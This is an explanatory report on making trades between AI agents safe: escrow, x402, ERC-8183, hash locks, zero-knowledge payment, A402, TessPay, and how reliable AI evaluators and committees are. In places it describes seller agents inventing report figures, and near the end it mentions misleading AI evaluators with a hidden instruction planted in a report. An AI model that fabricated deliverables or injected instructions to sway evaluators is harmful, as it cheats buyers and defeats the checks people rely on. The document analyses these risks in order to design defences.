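Sandholm and Wang show that if the items are neither generatable nor revocable, an offline third party cannot make the exchange safe through its powers over them. For example, if B makes an ordinary blockchain payment for a report that nobody has placed in escrow, and S cheats, the third party can neither supply the report nor return the money. It then needs a penalty large enough to satisfy the exit-cost condition. It could also certify that S cheated, but Pagnia and colleagues rank remedies that require an outside dispute below those that the system carries out automatically, even if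 the automatic remedy is only compensation.

An offline third party is also a poor choice for information that quickly loses its value. If the report contains prices that are valid for an hour, B gains little from receiving the key a day later. The third party cannot easily tell whether the report came too late, because only B knows when it arrived.

### Malicious agents, and agents that take turns as third party

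The exit-cost condition assumes that an agent won't give up money just to hurt another. This may be false if S works for one of B's competitors, or if a hacker controls it. In the earlier example with a deposit of 70, such an S may defect even though defecting earns it 10 less. B would then lose 30. Reliable escrow protects B's payment whatever S wants.

In *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024) consider agents between the purely self-interested and the purely destructive, which are willing to harm others, but not at their own expense, and may form alliances. A protocol is safe, or in their terms a *strong secure equilibrium*, if no alliance can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. The torn banknote is not safe by this definition, since B can keep the second half at no cost to itself and leave S 60 worse off.

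One proposal removes the need for a trusted outsider. Alice, Bob and Charlie each have an endless supply of items to exchange with the other two. Whenever two of them trade, the remaining one acts as their third party. Charlie could help Alice take Bob's item without giving anything in return, but Bob would then stop trading with both of them. Alice would have the stolen item, but Charlie would have lost a trading partner and gained nothing. Charlie therefore has no reason to help, and Alice cannot cheat without that help.

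The model also assumes that each agent waits to receive everything due in the current round before sending an item for the next. A cheat can therefore get away with at most one round's items.

The proposal relies on the trade continuing forever. If everybody knows that Friday's exchange is the last, Charlie has nothing to lose by helping Alice on Friday. The proposal also relies on nobody accepting a wrong in return for money. In the model, Charlie is wronged if it loses its trade with Bob without having cheated anyone, and no payment from Alice can make up for that. Real agents may accept such a payment. If Charlie expects to gain 10 from future trade with Bob, and Alice steals an item worth 100, Alice can pay Charlie 20 and both gain. The arrangement therefore suits agents that trade often and have a lot of future business to lose, but it gives little protection among strangers who can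 return under a new name.

A program can check whether a given protocol meets this standard. The method of Brice and colleagues treats the network as another player, which may help any agent that cheats by delaying messages but must eventually deliver them. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) proves that deciding whether a suitable equilibrium exists can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so the analysis is more practical for short protocols with few agents.

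### Agreeing on a mechanism when costs are private

Even when several mechanisms would be safe, B and S may prefer different ones. Suppose an online escrow would cost B 2 and S 8, perhaps because S needs its money quickly. An offline arrangement with deposits would cost B 5 and S 1. The offline arrangement costs less in total (6 rather than 10), but B prefers the escrow.

Each agent knows only its own costs. If they report these costs and choose the arrangement with the lower total, B can claim that the offline arrangement would cost it 10. The reported totals are then 10 for the escrow and 11 for the offline arrangement, so the agents choose the escrow. B saves 3 by lying, and S loses 7.

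Sandholm and Wang propose a negotiation protocol for this situation that is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each agent does best by reporting its true costs. A standard rule called the Clarke tax is one way to achieve this. An agent whose report changes the choice pays the amount by which the change hurts the other agent. If B lies, the choice changes from the offline arrangement, which S prefers, to the escrow. B then pays 7 to save 3, so it is better off telling the truth.

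When both agents are honest, S's report changes the choice from escrow to direct exchange, because B alone would have picked the escrow. S pays 3, which is what the change costs B. This brings S's total cost to 4, compared with 8 under the escrow. S can't pay the 3 to B, because B could then collect more by exaggerating its costs. The money has to go to somebody outside the deal, so the two agents lose 3 of the 4 they save by choosing well.

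The agents can keep the money between them if they base each payment on the average harm a report causes across all the costs the other agent might have. Honest reporting is then in an agent's interest only if those averages are about right and the other agent is honest too, so the choice of mechanism would again depend on what the agents believe about each other. For small purchases, a fixed default is probably better than either procedure.

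The table gives a starting point for such a default.

| Features of the deal | Suitable arrangement | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The price is a few cents | Direct payment under a spending cap | A cap that the agent cannot raise |
| Both agents would lose more future business than they could gain by cheating | Direct exchange | A correct estimate of what that business is worth to the other side |
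| The goods are useful in parts | Direct exchange in small steps | Parts small enough that leaving never pays |
| One large purchase from a stranger | Online third party that holds the payment | An honest third party and a fee well below the price |
| The information loses its value quickly | Online third party | Fast delivery and checking |
| A third party can reverse the payment | Buyer pays first, with an offline third party | A complaint made in time and a sound ruling on delivery |
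| A third party can release the payment and the key to the goods | Offline third party with encrypted commitments | Permanent records and a valid key |
| Nobody can reverse or release either item | Online third party, or an offline one backed by deposits | Deposits that at least match the gain from leaving |
| Three or more agents trade regularly and trust no outsider | Agents take turns as third party | No known last deal and no bribes |

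## Holding payment until delivery is accepted

For a large purchase from a stranger, B can use *escrow*, in which a third party or a program holds the payment until S meets a condition or a deadline passes. Before any work starts, B and S agree on an *acceptance condition*, the test a delivery must pass, and on an *evaluator*, the agent or program that applies the test. S receives this *conditional payment* only if the evaluator accepts the report.

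For the data report, the deal might run like this:

1. B and S agree on the price, the acceptance condition and the evaluator by Monday noon. Otherwise, both are free to look elsewhere.
2. B locks 100 in the escrow by Monday evening. If it doesn't, S drops the deal and has spent nothing.
3. S submits the report by Thursday evening. If it doesn't, B gets its money back.
4. The evaluator accepts or rejects the report by Friday evening.
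5. The escrow pays S or refunds B by Saturday.

The evaluation deadline is the hardest to get right. A buyer or seller who misses a deadline bears the consequences, but if the evaluator misses one, the escrow still has to give the money to one of them even though neither is at fault.

### ERC-8183, a draft escrow for agents

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a standard escrow program for agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It is still a draft.

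B creates a job with a description, an evaluator and an expiry time. While the job is *Open*, the agents set a price and B can still cancel. When B deposits the 100, the job becomes *Funded*, and B can no longer withdraw the money by itself. S does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a *hash* (a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes), and the job becomes *Submitted*. If the evaluator approves the work, the job becomes *Completed* and S receives the money. If the evaluator rejects it, the job becomes *Rejected* and B gets a refund. If the expiry time passes without a decision, anybody can trigger a refund to B, and the job becomes *Expired*.

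If the evaluator is honest and always answers in time, neither agent can lose its money or work to the other. The table shows what each agent can lose if the evaluator fails or sides with the other agent.

| State | What can happen next | B can lose | S can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | B funds the job or cancels it | 0 | 0, if S has not started |
| Funded, work not started | S submits, the evaluator rejects, or the job expires | 100 | 0 |
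| Funded, report finished | S submits, the evaluator rejects, or the job expires | 100 | 60 |
| Submitted | The evaluator approves or rejects, or the job expires | 100 | 60 |
| Completed | Nothing | 100, if the report is worthless | 0 |
| Rejected or Expired | Nothing | 0 | 60 |

If S submits a good report on time and the evaluator never answers, B gets its 100 back at expiry and S loses the 60 it spent. If B has already received the report, it keeps a report worth 140 and pays nothing. If the evaluator fails to answer one time in ten, S's expected gain falls from 40 to 30, and S would have to charge about 111 to bring it back to 40.

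The draft also lets B act as the evaluator. B then gains 140 by staying silent and 40 by approving, the same as if S had delivered first without escrow. The locked money shows that B is able to pay, but S still has to rely on B to approve the payment.

S can reduce this risk by keeping the report from B until the payment goes through. The escrow program stores only the reference to the report, so the agents have to arrange delivery separately. But if the evaluator approves a hash before B has a file it can open, S can take the money and keep the report.

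Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, tested a way around a silent evaluator. They ran the draft's sample escrow on a local blockchain, with jobs that required computing a document's hash. When one evaluator had full control, S received payment for only 8 of 16 correct submissions, because the evaluator rejected the others or stayed silent. When a program checked each result and S could start the check itself, S received payment for all 16. This works only for jobs that a program can check, and the check has to reach the blockchain before anybody triggers a refund.

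Alternatively, the escrow could pay S when the evaluator is silent. Sun and colleagues describe a similar protocol, proposed by the crypto exchange OKX, that releases payment after a window for disputes. Suppose 90% of deliveries are good and the evaluator misses 5% of all deals at random. In 1,000 deals, it then misses 45 good reports, which go unpaid if silence refunds B, and 5 bad ones, which are paid for if silence pays S. Paying S makes fewer errors in this example, but it also attracts cheats. A dishonest seller could submit worthless files at almost no cost and collect 100 from one attempt in twenty, so the share of bad deliveries would probably rise.

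### Deadlines, fees and other terms to check

ERC-8183 uses a single expiry time for both the work and the evaluation. If S submits an hour before expiry, the evaluator has only an hour to decide. Before accepting a job, S should therefore check that the expiry time leaves enough time for both, with some to spare. If the work takes three days and the evaluation one, an expiry time four days away is too soon, because S could still lose its payment if a transaction is slow. B chooses the expiry time, and the sample program accepts any time more than five minutes away.

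The sample program also lets the evaluator approve the work after the deadline, as long as nobody has triggered the refund. Sun and colleagues tested 12 late cases with an evaluator in full control, and S received payment in 8. If B wants its money back, it should claim the refund as soon as the deadline passes.

The draft protects B against a last-minute price rise by requiring the program to compare the price with the amount B expects. The sample program in the same document omits this check, so S, who sets the price, could raise it from 100 to 150 just before B pays. B can prevent this by allowing the program to withdraw no more than 100 from B's account.

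The sample program also lets an administrator change the fees on a job that B has already funded, to anything up to the whole payment. Whoever holds the highest administrator role can replace the program itself. B and S therefore depend on these people, though they may think they are relying on fixed rules. A deployed version could remove these powers, so the agents need to check the version they will use.

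B can attach a program, called a *hook*, that runs before or after most steps. A faulty or malicious hook can block the evaluator's approval until the job expires, so S should inspect it before starting work. Hooks can also put more of B's money at risk. Crapis and colleagues give the example of a client that hires an agent to convert one digital currency into another. Suppose B pays a fee of 10 and supplies 500 to convert. The escrow holds the 10, but the hook passes the 500 directly to S. If S disappears, B recovers its fee, but the published recovery steps include no way to get the 500 back.

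The draft has no procedure for disputes, and a rejection is final. A developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion forum objects that this leaves no remedy when the evaluator fails, and proposes letting two out of three reviewers decide. That system runs on a test network. Another forum member has announced an evaluator service, which also runs on a test network and still awaits an outside audit. The developer kit *erc8183 0.5.0* lists an escrow on the main network of the Monad blockchain, so agents can use the standard with real money, but the listing doesn't show that many do.

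### How x402 divides the risk

Most x402 purchases are far too small to justify using an evaluator. Whether B or S bears a loss depends largely on the order of payment and service. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. B sends a signed payment authorization, and an intermediary called a *facilitator* checks it. S then does the work, the facilitator sends the payment to the blockchain, and S delivers the result once the payment has gone through.

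If B bought the data report this way, S would spend 60 before being paid. The facilitator's check confirms that B could pay at that moment, but it does not lock the funds. B could spend them elsewhere while S is working, in which case the payment would fail and S would lose 60. B would not receive the report, but if the service were an action, such as sending a message or making a booking, B could still benefit from it. After a successful payment, the risk shifts to B, because S could keep both the 100 and the report.

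S can avoid working unpaid by requiring payment first. Sun and colleagues compared payment before work with payment after it, using the official x402 software on a local blockchain. Their test service computed a document's hash and recorded each completed request. They deliberately made some payments and services fail.

| Order | Service completed but unpaid | Payment used for the wrong resource | Payment made but no service |
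|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Payment in advance | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Payment in advance, tied to the request | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

Payment in advance solved S's problem but created one for B. When the service failed after payment, B had paid for nothing, and retrying did not help. Under the default order, the same failure came before payment, so B kept its money. The tests covered service failures but not a seller that deliberately withholds a finished result, and the default order does not protect B against such a seller.

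The wrong-resource test exposed a different weakness in basic payment authorizations, which specify an amount and a recipient but not the item. If S sells reports on two buildings at the same price, a payment for one can be used to buy the other. The researchers prevented this by having B sign both the payment and a code derived from its exact request.

These failures were few and induced, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. They still suggest that whether S works before being paid should depend on how much the work costs it. If a request costs S 0.001 to fulfil and the price is 0.05, S can afford to work first. If the work costs 60, S has good reason to ask for an advance or an escrow.

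The current version of x402 can support such arrangements. According to x402, version 2 separates the core specification from the software and the facilitators, so developers can add new payment schemes without rewriting the protocol. *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026), which the x402 Foundation merged in May 2026, adds a scheme for refundable payments. The scheme includes a two-phase option that reserves the money first and collects it later, as a hotel does with a guest's card. A seller might not offer this scheme, so B has to check which one the seller supports.

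Grigera Naón reports that the foundation launched under the Linux Foundation in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026) is a separate proposal for web payments, in which a server grants access after the client meets a payment demand. It is an Internet-Draft that expires in March 2027, not a finished standard.

### Hash locks

An escrow doesn't need an evaluator if collecting the payment also gives B what it bought. This is an *atomic exchange*, in which both transfers happen or neither does. A *hash lock* achieves it when the item sold is a secret key, such as the key to a report that S has encrypted.

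1. S sends B the encrypted report and the hash of the key. Nobody can feasibly work out the key from its hash.
2. B locks 100 in a program on a blockchain. The program will pay S if S reveals a key with that hash before a deadline.
3. S reveals the key and receives the 100. The key is now public, so B can use it to open the report.
4. If S does not reveal the key in time, B takes its money back.

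This relies on a secure hash function and a working blockchain. S should also reveal the key well before the deadline, because if the network is slow, B might read the key in S's pending transaction and still get its refund.

Hash locks also let two agents swap assets on different blockchains. Suppose S owns tokens on one blockchain and B has 100 on another. S chooses the key and locks its tokens for 48 hours, and B then locks its money under the same hash for 24 hours. When S reveals the key to collect the money, B can use it to collect the tokens. If B locked its money soon after S locked the tokens, B has almost 24 hours to collect them, even if S waits until the last minute to take the money. With equal deadlines, S could collect the money just before both locks expired and leave B no time to claim the tokens.

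A hash lock checks that S reveals the right key to the data report, but the file that key opens may be nonsense.

### Zero-knowledge contingent payment

*Zero-knowledge contingent payment* closes this gap for data that a program can check. It uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces B that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

1. B and S agree on a program that tests the report.
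2. S encrypts the finished report and sends it to B with the hash of the key. It adds a proof that the key with this hash opens the file and that the contents pass the test.
3. B checks the proof and locks 100 under the hash.
4. S reveals the key to collect the money, and B opens the report.

In a 2016 demonstration, Gregory Maxwell used this method to buy the solution to a large Sudoku from Sean Bowe for 0.1 bitcoin. A Sudoku suits the method well because a short program can check whether a solution is correct. For the data report, a program could check that every figure has a valid signature from an agreed data supplier, but not whether the analysis is good.

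The proof system must also be sound and set up honestly. In some versions, a buyer that prepares the starting values dishonestly can learn about the data without paying. Sun and colleagues also point to known attacks on earlier fixes to the method.

S can still lose money if B walks away before paying. S can produce the proof only after it has spent 60 on finishing the report, and B has no reason to lock its money before seeing the proof. This risk may not matter if S can sell the report to somebody else, but for custom work S would need an advance.

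### How A402 ties payment to a program

Li and colleagues' system, A402, is meant to cover services that are too complex for such proofs. It uses *secure enclaves*, isolated hardware that can prove which program it is running and keeps that program's data from the hardware's operator. S runs its service in one enclave, and a *vault* in another manages B's payments.

B first locks money in a *payment channel*. The two sides can then change how much of it belongs to each by exchanging signed messages, and only the opening and closing of the channel go on the blockchain. A purchase in the channel works as follows:

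1. The vault sets aside 100 and sends B's request to S. If S does not reply in time, the vault makes the money available again.
2. S's enclave produces the report, chooses a secret number *t* and encrypts the report under it. It sends the vault the encrypted report and an incomplete signature for the payment, which only *t* can complete.
3. The vault checks the incomplete signature and signs a conditional payment.
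4. S sends *t* to the vault, which opens the report for B and credits S with 100. If the vault does not confirm this in time, S can complete the signature and collect its money on the blockchain.

The second route in step 4 also reveals the secret, *t*. In the signature scheme that A402 uses, the incomplete signature contains a number *a*, and the completed one contains *a* + *t*. The vault already knows *a*, so it can subtract *a* from the published number to get *t*. For example, if *a* is 17 and the completed signature contains 22, then *t* is 5. The real numbers are far too large to guess. S therefore cannot collect the payment without giving the vault the means to open the report.

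S can still stop after step 3. It then receives nothing, but B may have to close the channel to free its money. A dishonest participant might also try to close the channel with an old balance, so somebody has to watch the blockchain and object within a set time.

A402 relies mostly on the hardware being secure. Li and colleagues assume that nobody can extract secrets from an enclave or change what its program does, and they don't consider attacks that infer secrets from, for example, timing or power use. If such an attack revealed *t* early, somebody could open the report without paying. The enclave also proves only that S ran the agreed program, so A402 still pays S if that program is a language model that invents a figure.

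The researchers tested a prototype on local Ethereum and Bitcoin test networks, using a fixed delay of 200 milliseconds in place of a real service. The payment steps added little to that delay, but the tests do not show how well a real AI service would run with them.

### Permission to pay and proof of work

The table compares what each system requires before S receives the money, and how far its development has come.

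| System | What leads to payment | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | B's signed authorization | Version 2, in wide use, though few payments are clearly from agents |
| AP2 | The user's signed approval | Specification version 0.2, from April 2026 |
| ERC-8183 | The evaluator's approval | Draft, with a listed escrow on at least one main network |
| Hash lock | The right key, before a deadline | Established, for example in Bitcoin's Lightning network |
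| Zero-knowledge contingent payment | The key to data that passes a test | Demonstrated with real money |
| A402 | A signature that reveals the key to the result | Prototype on test networks |
| TessPay | Evidence that S carried out the agreed task | Published design without measurements |

AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, uses signed records called *mandates* to show what the user asked for, what is in the cart and which payment the user approved. If S charges B for a report B never ordered, the mandates can prove it. But if S sends invented figures, the mandates would be the same as for a good report. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay also deal mainly with whether a recognised agent is acting for a cardholder, and leave bad deliveries to refunds and the card networks' dispute rules.

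Sun and colleagues assessed whether 12 systems and standards can establish that work meets the agreed requirements. None could do so fully. Seven offered partial support that depended on further assumptions, such as an honest evaluator. The other five, including AP2, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol from Tempo and Stripe, offered none. The researchers also examined 219 public feedback records about agents on Ethereum. Only two contained structured references to a payment, and neither identified the output the agent had delivered.

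*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes collecting evidence of the work before releasing the money. The system first records B's instructions as mandates and locks the payment in escrow. While S works, the system gathers proof of S's exchanges with websites and AI models, and it can also run S's program in an enclave. A group of computers checks this evidence. The escrow pays S if the evidence meets the agreed conditions and refunds B if it does not, or if time runs out.

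TessPay requires more checking as the price rises. Below $10, it relies mostly on B's authorization and a simple receipt, and combines many payments into one. Between $10 and $1,000, it requires the full evidence. Above $1,000, it adds further witnesses or an enclave, and it may allow time for a challenge before payment becomes final. A dishonest seller could try to split a $100 job into payments below $10 to avoid the stricter checks, so B would need a limit on its total payments to each seller.

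In TessPay, the payment software rather than the agents holds the keys that move money, so a manipulated agent cannot hand them over. But B and S have to trust whoever operates that software. They also depend on the agent that submits the evidence to the escrow. If it never does so, S goes unpaid for finished work, as happens in ERC-8183 when the evaluator never responds.

The evidence can show that S downloaded 50 property records and sent them to a particular AI model, but not that the model read them correctly. Goenka and colleagues leave checking the quality of outputs to future work, so B could still pay 100 for an incorrect report even if S followed the agreed process exactly.

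## Checking that the work was delivered as agreed

An escrow protects B only as well as its acceptance condition does. If the condition is "S delivers a report on the office market by Thursday", S can meet it with a page of invented prices, and the escrow will pay as designed. So before S starts work, the two agents have to turn what B wants into requirements that somebody can check.

### Writing a condition for the data report

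Suppose B wants to know which of 50 office buildings to bid for. It can start with the checks a program can run, then keep adding checks for whatever those miss until only matters of judgement remain.

| Requirement | Who checks it | How S could still pass with poor work |
|---|---|---|
| The file arrives by Thursday evening in the agreed format | A program | Leave it empty |
| It gives a rent, a sale price and a date for all 50 buildings | A program | Invent the figures |
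| Every figure matches a record signed by an agreed data supplier | A program | Use outdated records |
| Every record is the supplier's latest | A program | Add a summary that ignores the figures |
| The summary ranks the buildings by price per square metre and explains the ranking | A program for the ranking, an evaluator for the explanation | Give plausible reasons that miss a serious risk |

The condition should also require a hash of the finished file, so that B can confirm it received the file that the evaluator checked. The hash does not show whether the work is good. Sun and colleagues point out that the record of an ERC-8183 job can be identical for good and bad work, because the reference that S submits need not depend on the file's contents.

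Format rules can also be too strict. Sun and colleagues had eight AI models compute document hashes, and all 64 attempts produced the right hash. But nine of the final answers broke the format rules, and eight of those came from one small model. A more tolerant program recovered all nine without changing a hash.

Several narrow questions, such as whether the summary mentions every lease that ends within a year, work better than a requirement that the report be "useful". S can't know in advance what B will find useful, and an evaluator could reject almost any report on that ground. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, three AI judges agreed substantially on 1,306 judgements about narrow questions. The paper attributes this to questions that each test one thing and make sense on their own. *BenGER* (2026), which tests legal reasoning in German, found that AI and human graders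 agreed most on structured criteria and least on presentation. On several criteria, they agreed less when the answer was written by an AI, as S's report would be.

B can also check S's work against facts it already has. Suppose B holds reliable figures for five of the 50 buildings and doesn't tell S which ones. If S invents the figures for half the buildings, it has only about a 2.5% chance of escaping notice, since all five of B's buildings would have to be in the honest half. If S invents just five, that chance rises to about 58%. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching wholesale fabrication than a few false entries.

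### When passing the tests is not enough

Software developers have long used automatic tests as acceptance conditions, but these tests can accept incorrect work. The SWE-bench benchmark has AI agents fix problems in real programs and uses tests to check whether each fix works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit that later added more tests and found 345 incorrect fixes that had passed the original ones. Correcting the results changed 29 rankings.

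A fix can also pass the tests and still be unacceptable. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that the programs' maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that passed. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. B and S could allow one round of corrections before the evaluator decides, which matters particularly in ERC-8183, where a rejection is final.

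Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI observes that tests written to confirm one particular change may reject other valid solutions. If B's program accepts only one spelling of each street name, it could reject an accurate report.

### Paying for bad work and refusing good work

An evaluator can err by accepting bad work or by refusing good work. The table shows what each error costs if B receives the report only after acceptance and a worthless report costs S nothing to make.

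| | Good report | Worthless report |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | B gains 40, S gains 40 | B loses 100, S gains 100 |
| Evaluator refuses | B gains 0, S loses 60 | Neither gains or loses |

A stricter evaluator usually protects B at S's expense, and a more lenient one does the reverse. If the evaluator wrongly refuses a report that B already has, B gains 140 and S still loses 60, so B has a reason to want the error.

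The error rates also affect whether S does the work at all. Let *a* be the share of worthless reports that the evaluator accepts and *r* the share of good reports that it refuses. An honest S earns 100(1 − *r*) − 60 on average, and a cheating S earns 100*a*. With no deposit or reputation at stake, honesty pays at least as well only if

*a* + *r* ≤ 0.4.

In general, the limit is 1 − *c*/*P*, where *c* is what the work costs S and *P* is the price. If the evaluator accepts 10% of worthless reports and refuses 15% of good ones, S earns 25 from honest work and 10 from cheating. If it accepts 30% of worthless reports instead, S earns 30 by sending a worthless report, which is more than honest work earns. Refusing good work can therefore hurt B as well, because it makes honest work less attractive to S.

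An evaluator can meet the 40% limit if it has something to compare the work against. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI graded answers to legal questions that had official answers. Humans judged 72% of the answers correct. The AI rejected 15% of those and accepted about 3% of the rest, so its two error rates add up to about 18%. But B wouldn't need to buy the report if it already had an official answer to its question.

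Open-ended business analysis is closer to B's purchase. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), an AI grader gave scores 6.4 percentage points higher on average than human experts. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.54, close to the agreement among the experts. So AI evaluators are not consistently strict or lenient, and B should test one on a few reports of known quality before relying on it.

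### Who can start the check

In the hashing tests by Sun and colleagues, an evaluator with full control left half of the good work unpaid. The tests also included bad work. For each of four documents, the researchers set up seven cases before the deadline:

- In four cases the work was good. The evaluator approved it, approved it and then tried to do so again, rejected it, or stayed silent.
- In three cases the work was bad because S submitted a wrong hash, used the wrong input or replaced its submission.

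This gave 16 good and 12 bad submissions. The researchers ran them under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator has sole authority | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program checks the work, but only the evaluator can start it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program checks the work, and S can start it | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The program stopped every bad payment because the evaluator could no longer approve a wrong hash, but it helped honest sellers only once they could start it themselves. A deal therefore needs both a reliable test and a way for the seller to start it.

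The researchers chose the cases, including the evaluator's false approvals, so these numbers don't measure how often errors happen. "12 of 12" shows only what an evaluator with sole authority can do. Checking used between 3 and 21 times as much computation as a plain approval, because the program had to read and hash the whole document on the blockchain.

When a task needs judgement, S can't replace the evaluator with a program. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion forum suggests that the evaluator post its verdict to a program on the blockchain, where either agent can trigger the payment or refund. This helps if the evaluator goes offline after deciding, but not if it never decides.

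### How AI evaluators performed on 120 answers

Sun and colleagues also asked 14 AI models to rate 120 answers for helpfulness. People had already rated them from 0 to 4, and the researchers chose 24 with each score. They counted a score of 3 or 4 as adequate, so 48 answers deserved approval and 72 did not. The models saw the request, the answer and the scoring rules, but not the human scores.

| Evaluator | Below-standard answers approved | Adequate answers not approved | Sum of the two error rates |
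|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 of 72 | 4 of 48 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 of 72 | 17 of 48 | 74% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 of 72 | 19 of 48 | 66% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 of 72 | 25 of 48 | 74% |

The smallest model did little better than chance, since an evaluator that approved answers at random would have a sum of 100%, whatever share it approved. Qwen3.6 Plus approved the fewest bad answers but also failed to approve more than half of the adequate ones. All four sums are far above the 40% limit for the data report. If poor reports passed at these rates and cost nothing to make, S would earn more by sending one.

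That comparison is probably too harsh. A third of the below-standard answers had a human score of 2, just under the cutoff. An evaluator should find a worthless file easier to reject than those answers. The scoring rules were also broad, the kind B should avoid, and the human scores measured general helpfulness rather than whether the work met a contract.

Some models failed to give a usable verdict. GLM-5.3 gave none for 39 of the 120 answers, in 38 cases because it reached its output limit before finishing. In an escrow that refunds B at expiry, each missing verdict counts as a refusal. The researchers then used a program that could read verdicts despite untidy formatting. When they passed all the verdicts through the escrow, 91 jobs that would otherwise have expired ended in 67 payments and 24 explicit refusals, but 40 of the 67 payments were for below-standard answers.

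Committees did not solve the problem. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 below-standard answers alone. When Gemma 4 E4B also had to approve, the number fell to 17, but only because Gemma gave no usable verdict on two of them; it rejected none. With Ministral 3 3B as a third member, the number was 13 if all three had to approve and 34 if a majority was enough. Requiring every member to approve also left more adequate answers without approval.

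The researchers then formed every possible committee of one, three, five or seven from the eight smaller models they had run themselves. Under majority voting, the median committee of each size approved 44 or 45 of the 72 below-standard answers. Larger committees made the result depend less on which models B chose, but did not improve it. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the bad answers on their own, so the majority of a committee often approved bad answers too.

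### Why extra evaluators can add so little

Even good evaluators add less to a committee if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always err together. If one vote has an error variance of *v*, the average of *n* votes has a variance of

*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

With independent votes, it would be *v*/*n*. The committee is therefore as steady as a smaller group of independent evaluators, whose number is

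*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Seven evaluators whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent evaluators. However many evaluators B adds, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

Adding evaluators may not eliminate the risk of a wrong verdict. Suppose each evaluator errs 20% of the time, and in half of all cases they all rely on the same source. If that source misleads them in 20% of those cases, they will all err together in 10% of all cases, even if there are a thousand of them.

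Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although B would need to know the right answers to pick that model.

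Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same error rates. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since the three most closely correlated pairs all came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the questions included many on which people disagree, so B shouldn't apply the exact numbers to a data report. But on a test with clearer right answers, the nine models were still equivalent to only two independent judges.

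A panel can still outperform each of its judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product descriptions in online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions did so even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new model helped more than adding new instructions for the same model. B may do even better by combining different kinds of checks, such as a program that compares the figures with signed records and an AI that reads the summary.

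### Making bribery too expensive

Even an accurate evaluator may take a bribe. If it has no money at stake, it risks only its future business, and a new evaluator may have almost none to lose. A *bond* is a deposit that an evaluator forfeits if someone proves that it approved bad work.

Suppose payment requires *t* approvals, each evaluator puts up a bond of *b*, and an evaluator that approves bad work loses its bond with probability *q*. On average, a false approval costs the evaluator *qb*, so it will not accept a smaller bribe. To buy all *t* approvals, S has to pay at least *tqb*. If S gains *g* from a wrongful payment, bribery loses money when *tqb* > *g*, which means

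*b* > *g*/(*tq*).

If the gain is 100, three approvals are required and the chance of a penalty is 0.2, each bond must exceed 100/(3 × 0.2), or about 167. A five-member committee would then lock up about 833 in total to protect a payment of 100. If the chance of a penalty is only 0.05, each bond must exceed about 667.

That chance is the hardest number to estimate. A wrong hash is easy to prove, but two honest evaluators may disagree about whether an analysis is sound, and then nobody can safely seize a bond. Each bond must also cover only one job. If the same 167 stands behind ten jobs, an evaluator could take ten bribes and lose the bond only once. The penalty must not return to S, even indirectly, and S must not be able to run evaluators under other names without funding their bonds too.

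Honest evaluators will want payment for the risk of an unfair penalty. At a 1% risk, a bond of 167 costs each of them 1.67 per job on average. False refusals need a penalty as well as false approvals. Otherwise evaluators can protect themselves by refusing any report that looks doubtful, at S's expense, and B might bribe them to refuse a good one.

Bonds don't prevent honest mistakes. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker will either buy votes or cause a shared error, whichever is cheaper. If S can mislead three similar AI evaluators with one hidden instruction in the report, larger bonds won't stop the attack.

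The *ERC-8183* discussion forum has an early example of an evaluator with a stake. In April 2026, a service called AHM staked 100 tokens on a test network and rejected the first job it evaluated, giving the seller a score of 58.

### Disputes and challenge periods

A rule for disputes lets B and S correct some wrong verdicts. One common rule is a *challenge period*, in which a decision stands unless somebody objects by a deadline. This saves money because nobody has to examine deliveries that both sides accept.

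But B has to notice the problem and find it worth pursuing. Suppose a challenge costs 30 and B would win it 80% of the time. On the data report, B expects to recover 80, so it challenges. On a purchase of 30, it expects to recover only 24, so it doesn't challenge, and S can deliver poor work on small purchases without consequence. If the loser pays the cost of the challenge, B expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 = 18 on the same purchase, so it does challenge.

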